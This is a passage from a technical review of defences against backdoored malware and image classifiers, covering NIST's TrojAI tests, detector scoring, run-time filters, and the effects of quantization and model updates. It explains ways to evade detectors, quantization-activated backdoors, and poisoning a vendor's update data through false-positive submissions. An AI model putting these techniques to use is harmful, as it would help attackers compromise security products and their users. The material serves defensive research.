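| PBP, from Nguyen and colleagues | EMBER and AndroZoo | Explanation-guided attack (combined form) and Jigsaw Puzzle | The finished model and a clean set |
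| Filtering or patching clusters, from Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues | Network traffic and EMBER | Ordinary triggers and triggers that resemble normal traffic | The whole training set, but no trusted data |

A security firm that trains its own classifier could use any of the three but has no evidence about which is best. Nguyen and colleagues compared PBP with several kinds of fine-tuning, not with the other two malware defences. Their attack on EMBER got about 70% of malware past even an unpoisoned model, while Tian and colleagues measured how many poisoned files an attacker needs. Even results for the same defence are hard to combine, because Yang and colleagues tested one version of Activation Clustering and Severi and colleagues tested another, on different data.

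Separate tests also hide reversals. On CIFAR-100, NAD did well and Metasift did very poorly, but their results reversed on ImageNet-1K under the same procedure. Malware defences have rarely been tested on data, classifiers and attacks that their developers didn't choose, so similar reversals may exist among them. The image results suggest that published improvements over older methods will shrink in a common test, though nobody can say by how much.

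Copyright on harmless programs makes such a test harder to build. A benchmark could still distribute feature lists and trained classifiers, as the BackdoorBench website does with its backdoored models, and leave the original files with an organiser who checks that triggered programs still run. It would need a family-targeted attack as well as a general one, unpoisoned classifiers to measure what each trigger achieves without a backdoor, and a count of the harmless files that each repaired classifier blocks. The TrojAI programme has run sealed tests that included software classifiers, but researchers have no equivalent of BackdoorBench for comparing the defences in the table.

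## The TrojAI programme's sealed tests on image and software models

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme that began in 2020, gave detectors for image and software models the same test, using models it kept secret. The test reproduced the situation of a buyer who receives a finished model from an outside supplier and has to decide whether to trust it. Reese and colleagues describe how the tests worked and how well the detectors did.

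### How a sealed test works

Research teams under contract to the programme built the detectors. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, ran the tests with several partners, and outside teams could enter too. A typical detection round had six steps:

1. NIST and its partners trained a collection of models for one task, planted backdoors in about half of them, and divided the collection into training, test and holdout models.
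2. They published the training models and revealed which ones had backdoors. The teams developed their detectors on these.
3. Each team packed its detector into a container, a single file with all the software needed to run it, and sent the file to NIST.
4. NIST ran the container on the hidden test models in a virtual machine with no network access. For each model, the detector gave a probability that it contained a backdoor.
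5. NIST scored these probabilities and posted the result on a public leaderboard. The team could revise its detector and submit again, roughly every 12 hours.
6. NIST ran some detectors on the holdout models as well, to see whether a team had gradually fitted its detector to the test models over many submissions.

The programme withheld the test models from the teams because it wanted automatic tools, and teams with access could have inspected the models by hand. This made testing harder, since research software often needs its author's help to run. Official entries also had to include a way to retrain the detector on new models, so that it would still be useful after the round.

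NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 rounds between June 2020 and December 2024, after a trial round. Many of them concerned language models or agents that learn by trial and error. Altogether the programme produced 19,264 models, about half of them backdoored. About 35% of the models classify images, and 13% deal with files, network traffic or other software data.

### The rounds and the best scores

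The tables give the number of models in each round and the best AUROC that Reese and colleagues report. The scores for the Android round, the second network round and the Windows round are averages over several submissions by one team, so the best single submission may have scored slightly higher.

| Image round | Task | Training, test and holdout models | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Classification | 1,000 / 100 / 100 | 0.91 |
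| August 2020 | Classification | 1,104 / 144 / 144 | 0.91 |
| December 2020 | Classification | 1,008 / 288 / 288 | 0.92 |
| February 2021 | Classification | 1,007 / 288 / 288 | 0.93 |
| August 2022 | Locating objects in a picture | 144 / 144 / 144 | 0.96 |
| September 2022 | Classification | 288 / 216 / 216 | 0.97 |
| February 2023 | Locating objects in a picture | 121 / 185 / 180 | 0.93 |
| June 2024 | Repairing classifiers | 287 / 24 / none | – |

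| Software round | Task | Training, test and holdout models | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | Telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones | 120 / 120 / 120 | 0.99 |
| November 2023 | Telling malicious Android apps from harmless ones | 120 / 120 / 120 | 0.998 |
| February 2024 | Recognising the traffic of hijacked computers | 48 / 48 / 48 | 0.72 |
| March 2024 | The same, with randomised network addresses | 384 / 48 / 48 | 0.81 |
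| August 2024 | Naming the packer used on Windows malware | 120 / 462 / 462 | 0.72 |
| December 2024 | Git | 60 / 60 / 60 | – |

A chapter on one method gives an AUROC of 0.99 for September 2022, possibly from a different set of test models. The score tables for the two main detection methods don't include the Git round, presumably named after the system for tracking changes to code.

In the image rounds, the trigger was usually a coloured polygon on a traffic sign or a colour filter over the whole picture, and a model could contain up to four triggers. Many triggers worked on only one class of sign. The designers also put these triggers on pictures of other signs and left their labels correct, so that the model had to learn the combination of sign and trigger. A detector that looks for one pattern that works on every picture will miss such backdoors.

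The most successful detectors used trigger inversion or weight analysis. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that changes the model's answers, as Neural Cleanse does. Weight analysis uses only the model's parameters. It calculates statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and extreme values, and an ordinary classifier learns from the labelled training models which of these indicate a backdoor. One detector of this kind reached an AUROC of 0.99 in both the PDF and the Android rounds, and took 10 to 12 minutes to check all the models in a round.

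The same detector reached only 0.72 in the first network round. Reese and colleagues explain that a backdoor is harder to find in a large model because it can be hidden among more parameters. The network models are far larger than the PDF models, at about 60 megabytes each compared with 0.2. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the Windows models were much harder to judge than the Android models despite averaging about 3 megabytes, less than half the Android average.

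Having only two classes does not seem to be the problem either. Detectors got their best scores in either table on the PDF and Android classifiers, which have just two classes, although in the image round of September 2022 they correctly judged 76% of models with fewer than 15 classes and 87% of the others. Neural Cleanse's outlier test can't work with two classes, but weight analysis doesn't compare classes with one another.

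Some of the differences may be due to chance. With 24 clean and 24 backdoored test models, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, so the two network rounds may have been equally hard. It is also unclear whether having more training models in March helped.

### Triggers that leave the software valid

In the PDF, Android and network rounds, the designers used clean-label attacks and chose the trigger's features with SHAP, as Severi and colleagues had done. They then restricted each trigger to changes an attacker could make in a real file or message.

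The PDF classifiers read 135 numbers per file, such as the page count and the number of pieces of JavaScript. The trigger set 3 to 30 of these numbers to very common or very rare values. A tool called Mimicus then checked whether each altered list of numbers could be turned back into a valid PDF, and the designers discarded the lists that failed.

For Android, the designers used the Drebin data and allowed changes only to the permissions and hardware components named in an app's manifest, which an attacker can add as extra lines of text. The network classifiers treat the first 784 bytes of a connection as a greyscale picture of 28 by 28 pixels. The trigger could change only the payload, the content of a data packet, so that the packet's headers stayed valid. The designers wrote a program to find the bytes that were safe to change.

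In the Windows round, a new section of arbitrary bytes was added to each file. The classifier, a version of MalConv, had to name the file's packer, the tool used to compress or disguise the program. The backdoor made it more likely to answer "UPX", a common packer. Every file was malware, and naming the wrong packer did not label any of it as harmless, so the result is only indirect evidence about backdoors that make malware pass as harmless.

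These checks show that the altered files and packets had a valid format, but altered malware may no longer work, as Severi and colleagues found. This matters less for TrojAI than for a study of attacks, because the teams had to find the backdoor in the model, and a backdoor leaves the same traces there whether or not the triggered files run.

The designers of the Android round tried some existing detectors on it beforehand to make sure it would be difficult. The best was a classifier that uses gradients, which measure how a model's output responds to small changes. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against the combined form of the explanation-guided attack, in which the trigger's values fit together as they do in real apps. In the round itself, three submissions by one team averaged 0.998.

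The designers' check was evidently a poor guide to the round's difficulty. The teams had 120 labelled models to learn from and may have built better detectors. The round may also have contained few examples of the combined attack. A defender would want a separate score for that attack before relying on the 0.998, because an overall AUROC can hide a weakness against one kind of backdoor, as the designers' 0.87 did.

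### Cross-entropy and confident mistakes

At first, TrojAI ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which measures how far the stated probabilities are from the truth. For one model it is

−[ y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p) ]

where p is the detector's probability that the model has a backdoor, and y is 1 if it has one and 0 if it doesn't. The score is the average over all models, and lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. In the early rounds, the teams had to reach about half of that, 0.345.

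This measure penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a detector checks five backdoored and five clean models. It gives each backdoored model a 0.99 probability of being backdoored and gives four of the clean ones 0.01, but it gives the last clean model 0.999. The nine correct answers each add about 0.01 to the total and the mistake adds 6.91, so the average is 0.70, slightly worse than the score of a detector that always answers 0.5.

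Now suppose the team moves every probability towards the middle, so that 0.99 becomes 0.90, 0.01 becomes 0.10 and 0.999 becomes 0.91. The average falls to 0.34, which is low enough to pass, even though the detector has no new information about the models and still makes the same mistake. Its AUROC stays at 0.80 because the ranking has not changed, and the five backdoored models still outrank four of the five clean ones.

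Teams soon discovered that they could lower their cross-entropy by adjusting their probabilities, with little change in AUROC. In the image round of September 2022, one team's cross-entropy fell from 0.35 to 0.26 over a series of submissions, while its AUROC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966. In the PDF round, the submission with the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, gave every model a probability of either 0 or 0.92. Its AUROC was 0.958, while the submission with the best AUROC, 0.992, had a cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme made AUROC its main measure because teams were spending so much effort on adjusting probabilities.

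The AUROC has the opposite fault, because it measures how well a detector ranks models, but a buyer with only one model to check needs to know which score should count as a warning. The PDF submission with two values is easy to interpret in this respect. If half of the 120 test models had backdoors, its two scores are what we would expect from a detector that caught all 60 backdoored models and wrongly flagged five of the 60 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 8.3% across models.

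The Windows round suggests how a poor threshold can lead detectors to reject most clean models. Reese and colleagues analysed five of the better submissions, which had an average AUROC of 0.72. Their breakdown implies that, with a cutoff of 0.5, these detectors judged 83% of the backdoored models correctly but only 28% of the clean ones. A higher cutoff would have balanced the errors better, but the AUROC gives no way to choose one. In the first network round, the weight-analysis detector with an AUROC of 0.72 had a cross-entropy of 0.97, so its probabilities scored worse than a constant prediction of 0.5.

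Publishing both measures would show whether a detector separates backdoored models from clean ones and whether its probabilities are accurate. Evaluators would still need its true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, but most of these rounds are too small to measure that.

### When a poor model looks like a backdoored one

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme, and one cause was ordinary misclassification. Trigger searches look for inputs that a model consistently misclassifies. A badly trained model may do this without any trigger, for instance because it often confuses two similar signs. Several teams added filters to remove such cases.

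In two of the software rounds, detectors did worse on the less accurate clean models. In the second network round, three detectors correctly judged 94% of the clean models that raised few false alarms about network traffic, but only 56% of those that raised more. The lower figure is based on just six models. In the Windows round, the detectors correctly judged 33% of the more accurate clean models and 26% of the less accurate ones.

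The designers tried to limit the problem by making the models as accurate as they could. They also trained the models to resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a finished model, because a patch that does this is hard to tell from a planted trigger. Natural triggers also caused false alarms, and they are common in models without this training, such as those of August 2020.

The tests excluded models that failed the accuracy standard. The programme ended up with 28,235 unused models, many of them surplus. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, which offers them to researchers, warns that some may be poorly trained. The published scores therefore apply to well-trained models, and a buyer who checks models of mixed quality should expect more false alarms. Running detectors on the rejected models without backdoors would be a good way to measure the increase.

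### Did the teams overfit?

A detector can overfit the published training models, overfit the test models through repeated submissions, or work only on the kind of models in one round. Reese and colleagues looked for all three problems in the 2020 and 2021 image rounds.

To check the first two, they compared detectors' scores on the training, test and holdout models of the February 2021 round. Several detectors did much better on the training models than on the hidden test and holdout models. Three early submissions from a team led by the company Perspecta and researchers at Purdue and Rutgers universities did very well on the training models but poorly on both hidden sets. The team's next version did worse on the training models but better on the hidden ones, and passed the round. Results on the training models alone would have made the earlier versions look better.

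Scores were not noticeably better on the test models than on the holdout models, so repeated submissions do not seem to have revealed much about the test models. NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020), a message to participants, reaches the same conclusion about the first round, in which several teams also met the passing standard on the holdout models.

In the third check, the evaluators ran detectors from the image rounds of August 2020, December 2020 and February 2021 on the models from all three rounds. The results were less reassuring. Some of the December detectors did well on December's models but poorly on those from the other two rounds. One team learned to generalise, and its February detectors also worked well on the August models and fairly well on the December ones. Another team's February detectors worked well only on the February models.

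The same organisation trained the image classifiers for all three rounds with similar methods, so the models changed only modestly between rounds, but that was enough to disrupt some detectors. The evaluators wanted to run the older detectors on the September 2022 models, but they could not load the files because of a newer version of the underlying software library. A buyer would face the same problem with a detector that nobody maintains.

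The test sets also cover a tiny fraction of the possible models. The evaluators estimate that the settings they could vary in the February 2021 round allow about 900 million different models, of which they tested 288.

### Backdoors that work only some of the time

An attacker might accept a lower ASR if it made the backdoor harder to find. A trigger that gets one malicious file in five past a detector is still useful to an attacker who can send hundreds of files. Such a backdoor would plausibly leave fainter traces in the model.

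TrojAI has little evidence on image or software backdoors with a low attack success rate. Its dedicated study of such backdoors used language models, and the leftover models include some that NIST held back because the trigger did not work often enough. The designers had a good reason to exclude these models, since a backdoor that hardly works would blur the line between clean and backdoored models. But this also removed many of the cases a cautious attacker might prefer.

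Among the models that passed, the relation between ASR and detection is inconsistent:

- In the PDF round, detectors judged 86% of backdoored models correctly when the trigger was most effective, and 93% of the others.
- In the Android round, they judged 97% correctly when at least 98.9% of triggered malware got through, and 87% of the others. Only seven models were in the first group.
- In the Windows round, how well the trigger worked made almost no difference.

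These figures come from comparing models that also differ in other ways, such as the number of layers and the size of the trigger. To isolate the effect of ASR, an experiment would have to keep everything else fixed and include ASR values well below 90%.

Some triggers in the Android round would probably have hidden most malware from a clean model too. For 18 of the 60 backdoored models, the data suggest that a clean model would have missed at least 87% of the malware carrying the trigger. The detectors judged 94% of these models correctly, compared with 86% of the rest. A detector can therefore correctly identify tampering that gained the attacker very little.

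The amount of poison may matter more than the ASR. In the second network round, detectors found 94% of the models whose designers had planted at least 15,000 poisoned samples, but only 62% of those with fewer. Again, the smaller group has only seven models. The difference is consistent with the theory behind Spectral Signatures, in which rare poison is harder to find, although that method inspects training samples and these detectors inspected trained models.

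### The image repair round

In June 2024 the programme held a round on repairing image classifiers. Teams received 287 public models and submitted repair methods, which NIST applied to 24 hidden models, some clean and some backdoored. NIST then measured accuracy on clean and triggered pictures and calculated the Fidelity score. For a clean model, the attack part of the score counts as 1, so a repair loses points only for damaging the model.

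The most detailed results come from SRI International, a research institute. Its method, permutation symmetric meta analysis (PSMA), runs a second network alongside the suspect classifier. The second network compares the classifier's internal activity on each new picture with its activity on 300 reference pictures. One version rejects pictures that seem to carry a trigger, and another corrects the activity so the classifier gives the right label.

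| Method | ASR after repair | Clean accuracy, backdoored models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting pictures | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activity | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

(Reese and colleagues give the last score as 0.94 in one place and 0.97 in another. The other numbers in the row fit 0.94.)

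The best result is impressive, particularly because clean models lost little accuracy, whereas pruning nearly halved it. However, SRI trained its network on 288 traffic-sign classifiers from the September 2022 round, half of them backdoored, along with example pictures carrying the real triggers. A buyer would rarely have such a collection. The network also leaves the suspect model's parameters unchanged, so the backdoor becomes active again if somebody uses the model without the network.

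The method is also sensitive to its reference pictures. In a separate test on the 2022 models, the attack success rate was 18% with suitable reference pictures and 29% with pictures from a different source. The rate was 26% when five of the 300 reference pictures were poisoned. An attacker who could add a few poisoned pictures to the reference set would therefore weaken the defence, though not disable it.

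Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody yet knows how to remove a backdoor completely without harming the model, and that a defender can't be certain a repaired model is clean. The results support this for practical methods. Even the best repair left 7% of attacks working, although it faced familiar kinds of trigger and had a great deal of help. Fidelity also cannot show that a backdoor is completely gone, because it measures only whether the known trigger still works. Min and colleagues used a handful of poisoned pictures to restore backdoors that seemed to have been removed, and the TrojAI score does not include this test.

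Exact purification lasted in their tests, so the unsolved problem is how a defender who doesn't know the trigger can remove the backdoor. TrojAI offers no evidence on repairing software models, since its repair rounds covered only image and language models.

### Do detectors transfer from images to software?

The programme also concluded that a detection technique that works well for one kind of AI often fails for another. The general idea may carry over, but the teams had to do a lot of work to adapt it. This conclusion fairly reflects their experience, though no experiment tested it directly. A detector built for image classifiers usually can't process a PDF classifier, so the evaluators could not run the same detector unchanged on both.

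SRI used one method in several rounds, retraining it each time, and its results are the closest thing to a test of whether a defence works on both images and files. The method examines the gradients of a model's parameters on inputs with suspected triggers. Its AUROC was 0.90 on the image classifiers of September 2022 and 0.91 on the PDF classifiers, but 0.51, about chance, on the object-detection models of February 2023, which also take images.

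Weight analysis has a similar record. A simple linear version did very well on the image classifiers of September 2022 but had an AUROC of only 0.52 on the object-detection models of February 2023. The best scores in the software rounds range from 0.72 to 0.998. Whether a model handles images or software is therefore a poor predictor of whether a detector will work on it. The task, how the models were trained and the supply of labelled examples seem to matter at least as much.

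If a supplier adapts a well-known public model, a detector can subtract the original weights and examine only what has changed. Two models trained from scratch can differ in almost every parameter even when both are clean. The designers therefore trained models from scratch when they could, which made weight analysis harder but may have given trigger inversion a relative advantage.

The programme's advice also applies to buyers. A high score in one round is a reason to try a detector on similar models, but buyers need to run a new test before using it on anything else.

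### Conditions the rounds left out

About half of the test models had backdoors, probably a far higher proportion than among the models a buyer would encounter, so the share of warnings that were correct in a round can't be applied to real purchases.

The rounds also lacked an attacker who responds to the leading detectors. The designers made later rounds harder and tried existing detectors on the Android models beforehand, but they fixed the test models before the teams submitted anything. One of the programme's own teams showed that an informed attacker could evade gradient-based searches for triggers without making the backdoor less effective. Its attack, GRASP, makes the model's output change less abruptly around triggered inputs, which removes the signal these searches follow.

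The same designers made the training and test models with the same kinds of attack, which gave detectors that learn from labelled models an advantage that buyers seldom have. The programme reduced the number of training models over time, and in some later rounds it released only one clean and one backdoored model. The PDF and Android rounds still provided 120 each, and it is unknown how much the near-perfect scores in those rounds depend on having that many.

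The programme excluded backdoors built into a model's architecture, on the grounds that a buyer can compare the design with published ones. It also mostly excluded methods that search the training data. None of the software rounds described here used a backdoor that protects a single malware family, and MNTD could hardly distinguish models with this kind of backdoor from clean ones. The Android apps date from 2010 to 2012. A detector of backdoors in current malware classifiers would have to handle newer software and probably larger models.

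## From published scores to a classifier in use

Researchers often test run-time defences on an even mix of clean and triggered inputs. Yang and colleagues tested STRIP this way, as did D'Onghia and colleagues. But a classifier in use receives almost only clean inputs and has little time to process each one. It may also run in a compressed form, on data that changes from month to month.

### When almost every file is clean

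Suppose a malware classifier receives 1,000,000 files, of which 100 carry a trigger. A run-time filter catches 95% of the triggered files and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It flags 95 triggered files and 9,999 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and triggered files, about 99% of the same filter's alarms would be correct.

The difference comes from the base rate, π, which is the share of all inputs that carry a trigger:

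share of alarms that are correct = TPR × π / [ TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π) ]

| FPR on clean files | False alarms per million files | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 90% |

The table assumes that the filter catches 95% of triggered files at every setting. That is optimistic, because a stricter threshold usually catches fewer.

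For half the alarms to be correct, the filter could flag only about one clean file in 10,500. Published tests use much looser limits. In its main comparison on CIFAR-10, *BaDExpert* sets its own false-positive rate at 1% and STRIP's at 10%. Anderson and Roth, who were not studying backdoors, reported how much malware their basic EMBER classifier caught at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which gives some idea of how low the rate must be in malware detection. Even at that rate, more than 90% of the filter's alarms would be wrong, adding to the false alarms that the product's ordinary classifier already raises.

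Low false-alarm rates are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that a filter flags fewer than one clean file in 10,500, a tester would have to run it on about 31,500 clean files and get no false alarms. The STRIP tests on malware used 1,000 or 2,000 clean files.

A filter that is useless for blocking files may still help in choosing which ones to examine further. In the example, it narrows a million files to about 10,000, which include 95 of the 100 triggered ones. This would be a large benefit to a firm that has the capacity to run 10,000 files in a sandbox, but not a million.

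The figure of 100 triggered files is invented, and a firm cannot know the real number. If nobody has planted a backdoor in its classifier, every alarm is false.

The same arithmetic applies to checking models. For the TrojAI detector that probably caught every backdoored PDF classifier but also flagged 8.3% of the clean ones, 92% of warnings would have been correct. If only one purchased model in 1,000 had a backdoor, about 1% of warnings would be correct. But a buyer checks far fewer models than a security product checks files, so the buyer can examine each flagged model more closely.

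### The cost of checking each input

Two run-time detectors for images, SCALE-UP and BaDExpert, make very different demands on the operator.

SCALE-UP relies on triggers surviving extreme brightening. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *SCALE-UP*, multiply every pixel value in an incoming picture by 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11, cap the results at maximum brightness, and classify the five copies. The score is the share of copies that keep the original label:

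score(x) = (number of n in {3, 5, 7, 9, 11} for which f(n·x) = f(x)) / 5

As a picture is washed out, the model's label for it tends to change if the picture is clean and tends to stay the attacker's label if it contains the trigger. The method detects this difference from the model's labels alone, so it also works for someone who uses a model over the internet.

BaDExpert needs the model's parameters. The defender makes two copies of the suspect model and trains one of them briefly on clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. With a small learning rate, this copy forgets much of its ordinary task but keeps the backdoor. The other copy trains on the same pictures with correct labels, which weakens the backdoor. When the suspect model gives an incoming picture the label ỹ, the defender compares how strongly the two copies support it:

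score = P_correct(ỹ | x) / P_wrong(ỹ | x)

P_correct and P_wrong are the probabilities from the copies trained on correct and wrong labels. A low score suggests a trigger, because the copy that kept the backdoor agrees with the suspect model and the other copy doesn't. The working version adjusts this ratio slightly.

| | SCALE-UP | BaDExpert | STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra model calls per input | 5 | 2 (one to each copy) | 100 in the tests by Yang and colleagues |
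| Access needed | Predicted labels | Model parameters | Predicted probabilities |
| Clean data | None, or 100 pictures per class in tests of a second version | 2,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 | About 100 inputs to mix in |
| Preparation | None for the basic version | Fine-tuning two copies | Setting a threshold |

Guo and colleagues report that classifying a picture with SCALE-UP takes only about 5% longer than without a defence, because they send the copies through the model together and the hardware processes them in parallel. The model still has to classify six pictures instead of one, so an operator whose hardware is already fully used would need up to six times as much. By the same reasoning, BaDExpert needs about three times the computation, and it has to keep three models in memory. The extra computation or memory could be a problem for an antivirus program on a customer's laptop.

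Extra access and computation seem to improve detection. Over 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. In these figures, a blocked picture counts as a failed attack if it contains the trigger and as a mistake if it is clean. The benchmark by Abad and colleagues seems to leave out blocked pictures, so its much higher attack success rate for BaDExpert is not comparable with these figures.

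SCALE-UP had an average AUROC of about 0.93 on CIFAR-10 in its own paper, but in the tests for *BaDExpert* it averaged 0.835 on CIFAR-10 and 0.627 on German traffic signs. Many of the attacks in the *BaDExpert* tests used low poisoning rates, while Guo and colleagues, who developed SCALE-UP, used enough poison for every attack to succeed at least 98% of the time. Their theoretical argument for SCALE-UP also assumes heavy poisoning, so weaker backdoors may be harder for it to detect.

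At the threshold used in the *BaDExpert* tests, SCALE-UP blocked so many clean pictures that accuracy fell by 15.7 points on CIFAR-10 and 36.4 points on traffic signs. Many photographs of traffic signs are dark, and brightening may make them easier to read, in which case a clean picture would keep its label and look suspicious.

Neither method makes it easy to set a very low false-positive rate. The basic version of SCALE-UP has only six possible scores, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. If one clean picture in 50 keeps its label in all five copies, any threshold that flags pictures at all will have a false-positive rate of at least 2%.

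BaDExpert's scores are continuous, and the suggested threshold cuts off the lowest 1% of scores on the clean set. With 2,000 pictures, that means the lowest 20. The set is too small to choose a threshold for a rate of 0.01%, which would correspond to a fifth of a picture. The two copies have also been trained on these pictures, so the pictures may score as cleaner than new ones would, and the detector may block more than the intended 1% of new clean pictures.

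An attacker who knows which defence is in use can weaken both SCALE-UP and BaDExpert. Guo and colleagues trained a backdoor that stops working when the image is brightened, which reduced SCALE-UP's AUROC to 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Random noise easily disrupted this backdoor, so they suggest adding noise as well, though an attacker could presumably train against that too. A trigger designed to avoid activating BaDExpert's wrongly trained copy of the model reduced its AUROC from an average of 0.99 to 0.87. This trigger also made the attack less reliable, and it succeeded only 73.5% of the time even without a defence.

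SCALE-UP can't be applied directly to Android features recorded as zeros and ones. Multiplying those values by three and capping them at one leaves them unchanged, so every app would keep its label and look triggered. BaDExpert doesn't alter the input, so it might be easier to adapt, but its published tests use only images.

### When the operator compresses the model

Operators often compress a trained network so that it runs faster and uses less memory. A common method is quantization, which rounds the model's parameters to a small set of values. For b bits, a parameter θ becomes

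Q(θ) = s · clamp( round(θ/s), −2^(b−1), 2^(b−1) − 1 ), with s = max|θ| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

The function "clamp" keeps the rounded number within the two limits. If the largest parameter is 1.27, the step s is 0.01 at 8 bits and about 0.18 at 4 bits. A parameter of 0.234 then becomes 0.23 at 8 bits and 0.18 at 4 bits.

Pandey and Ye (2025), in *Quantization Blindspots*, tested how quantization affects five defences: Neural Cleanse, Activation Clustering, STRIP, Spectral Signatures and Fine-Pruning. They planted a BadNets backdoor in one classifier for CIFAR-10 and another for German traffic signs, with a 3-by-3 white square as the trigger and a poisoning rate of 10%. According to their abstract, 8-bit quantization reduced the detection rate of all the defences to 0%, while the attack success rate stayed above 99%.

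The detection rate fell from only 20%, or two successes in ten tests at full precision. Both successes came from Neural Cleanse. The other four defences had already failed on both models, so their results can't show any harm from quantization.

The test procedure may explain some of those failures. Pandey and Ye write that each defence received the model and a set of clean data. Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures look for poisoned samples in a training set, and STRIP looks for triggered inputs, so if the code follows this description, the data contained nothing for these three to detect. Pandey and Ye reported no tests on clean models, so the false-positive rate is unknown.

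The main result therefore depends on Neural Cleanse and two models. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse found a pattern of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. This gives an anomaly index of about 2.9, above the threshold of 2. On the 8-bit model, the listed patterns all had a size of 27.9, and the spread between classes was zero.

Pandey and Ye think that rounding distorts the search until it finds the same poor solution for every class, but a fault in the set-up seems more likely. They used a "dynamic" quantization function from the software library PyTorch, whose documentation, *Quantization*, says that this method does not cover convolution layers. Their network, a ResNet-18, consists almost entirely of such layers, so the function probably compressed only the last layer. A user on PyTorch's forum describes this outcome with a larger ResNet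 in *How could I quantize models recursively and load the quantized model*. Compressing only the last layer would also explain why clean accuracy and attack success were the same, to the first decimal place, before and after quantization.

According to the documentation, quantized operations support only the forward pass, the calculation from input to output. Neural Cleanse also needs the reverse calculation, which shows how to change a picture to move it towards a class. Without it, the search could not improve its pattern, so one would expect identical results for every class. A defender could avoid this problem by copying the rounded parameters into an ordinary full-precision network and searching there.

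The 4-bit tests support this explanation, because Pandey and Ye ran them that way. Neural Cleanse still detected the backdoor in the traffic-sign model, although 4-bit rounding is much coarser. It missed the backdoor in the CIFAR-10 model, but the rounding had also cut that model's clean accuracy from 90.8% to 52.7%, and few operators would use such a model. Only a rerun with a different implementation could settle the question.

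An earlier study, *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* (2021), had more success with 8-bit models. Neural Cleanse detected backdoors in four of nine image classifiers compressed with Google's TensorFlow Lite, and triggered inputs again stood out in an example with STRIP. Two other detectors, ABS and MNTD, failed. The paper attributes MNTD's failure partly to the compressed models' outputs, which are whole numbers from −128 to 127, while the detector is designed for continuous values. Quantization can therefore make a particular detector fail without preventing detection in general.

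Pandey and Ye advise defenders to check a model before compressing it. This advice fails against the attack in the 2021 paper, which exploits the rounding of parameters during compression. The attacker first trains a backdoored model and then trains the backdoor away, while keeping every parameter close enough to its old value to round to the same number. A parameter that rounds to 23 steps, for example, can lie anywhere between 22.5 and 23.5. The attacker delivers the full-precision model, in which the trigger worked at most 1.04% of the time across the nine classifiers. After the customer's routine compression, it worked at least 98.79% of the time. *Nearest is Not Dearest* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2024) proposes a defence against such backdoors.

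Whoever compresses the model can also add a backdoor. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes an attack that does this by choosing how to round each parameter, with no further training. It is less effective at 8 bits than at 4, but can still reach an attack success rate of nearly 100%. Checking the original model can't reveal a backdoor added during compression, so an operator needs to test the compressed version that will run.

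### New malware and regular updates

Malware changes over time, so a classifier trained on old files gradually gets worse. D'Onghia and colleagues trained two networks that read raw bytes, MalConv and AvastNet, on malware from 2015 to 2017, then updated both with malware from 2018. An update without poisoned files raised the share of test malware caught from 84% to 99% for AvastNet and from 94% to 96% for MalConv.

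Ageing also raises the clean-model baseline, since the outdated AvastNet missed 16% of malware without any trigger.

A time-ordered test trains on older files and tests on newer ones, as a real detector must. A random split lets the classifier learn from files newer than some of those it is tested on. Pendlebury and colleagues argued for time-ordered testing in the TESSERACT study, and D'Onghia and colleagues followed its recommendations where they could. D'Onghia and colleagues could not date the harmless files, because Windows software has no single official source, and they used equal numbers of malicious and harmless files because they couldn't collect enough harmless ones for a more realistic ratio. EMBER2024, like EMBER, keeps its newest files for testing.

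Attack results also change with the data. For example, before Utomo and colleagues improved the combined explanation-guided attack, it was far weaker on EMBER2024 than on EMBER. A defence tested only on EMBER may have faced a stronger attack than it would on current software, or just a different one.

A run-time filter's threshold also goes out of date. If an operator sets it to flag 1% of last year's harmless files, new compilers and software libraries may make this year's files look more unusual and raise the false-positive rate. The operator would have to keep measuring that rate on recent files known to be harmless.

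Regular retraining can remove a backdoor. D'Onghia and colleagues planted backdoors triggered by a fixed string of bytes and found that further training on a small clean dataset neutralised them. They did not report the same test for their latent trigger, which has no fixed bytes. A firm's normal updates are also less reliable than the retraining in this experiment, because nobody can guarantee that the new files are clean. Min and colleagues found that a handful of poisoned images could revive an old backdoor in an image classifier, and a handful of poisoned files might do the same in a malware classifier.

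Attackers can also exploit updates. D'Onghia and colleagues, whose attacks all poison the data for an update, suggest submitting harmless files that the current product wrongly flags as malware. A firm is eager to correct such mistakes, so it is more likely to add these files to its training data. The files also have a higher loss than files the classifier already labels correctly, so training on them changes its parameters more.

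The latent trigger's success depends on what the attacker knows. An attacker with complete knowledge of MalConv got all 4,000 test files past the updated classifier at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. An attacker who knew the network's design and 20% of its original training data, but not its parameters, succeeded 38% of the time at a poisoning rate of 3%. With no knowledge of the data, an attacker succeeded at most 32% of the time, at a poisoning rate of 9%. Keeping its model and data secret therefore gives a security firm some protection, although letting through nearly one file in three would still be a serious failure.

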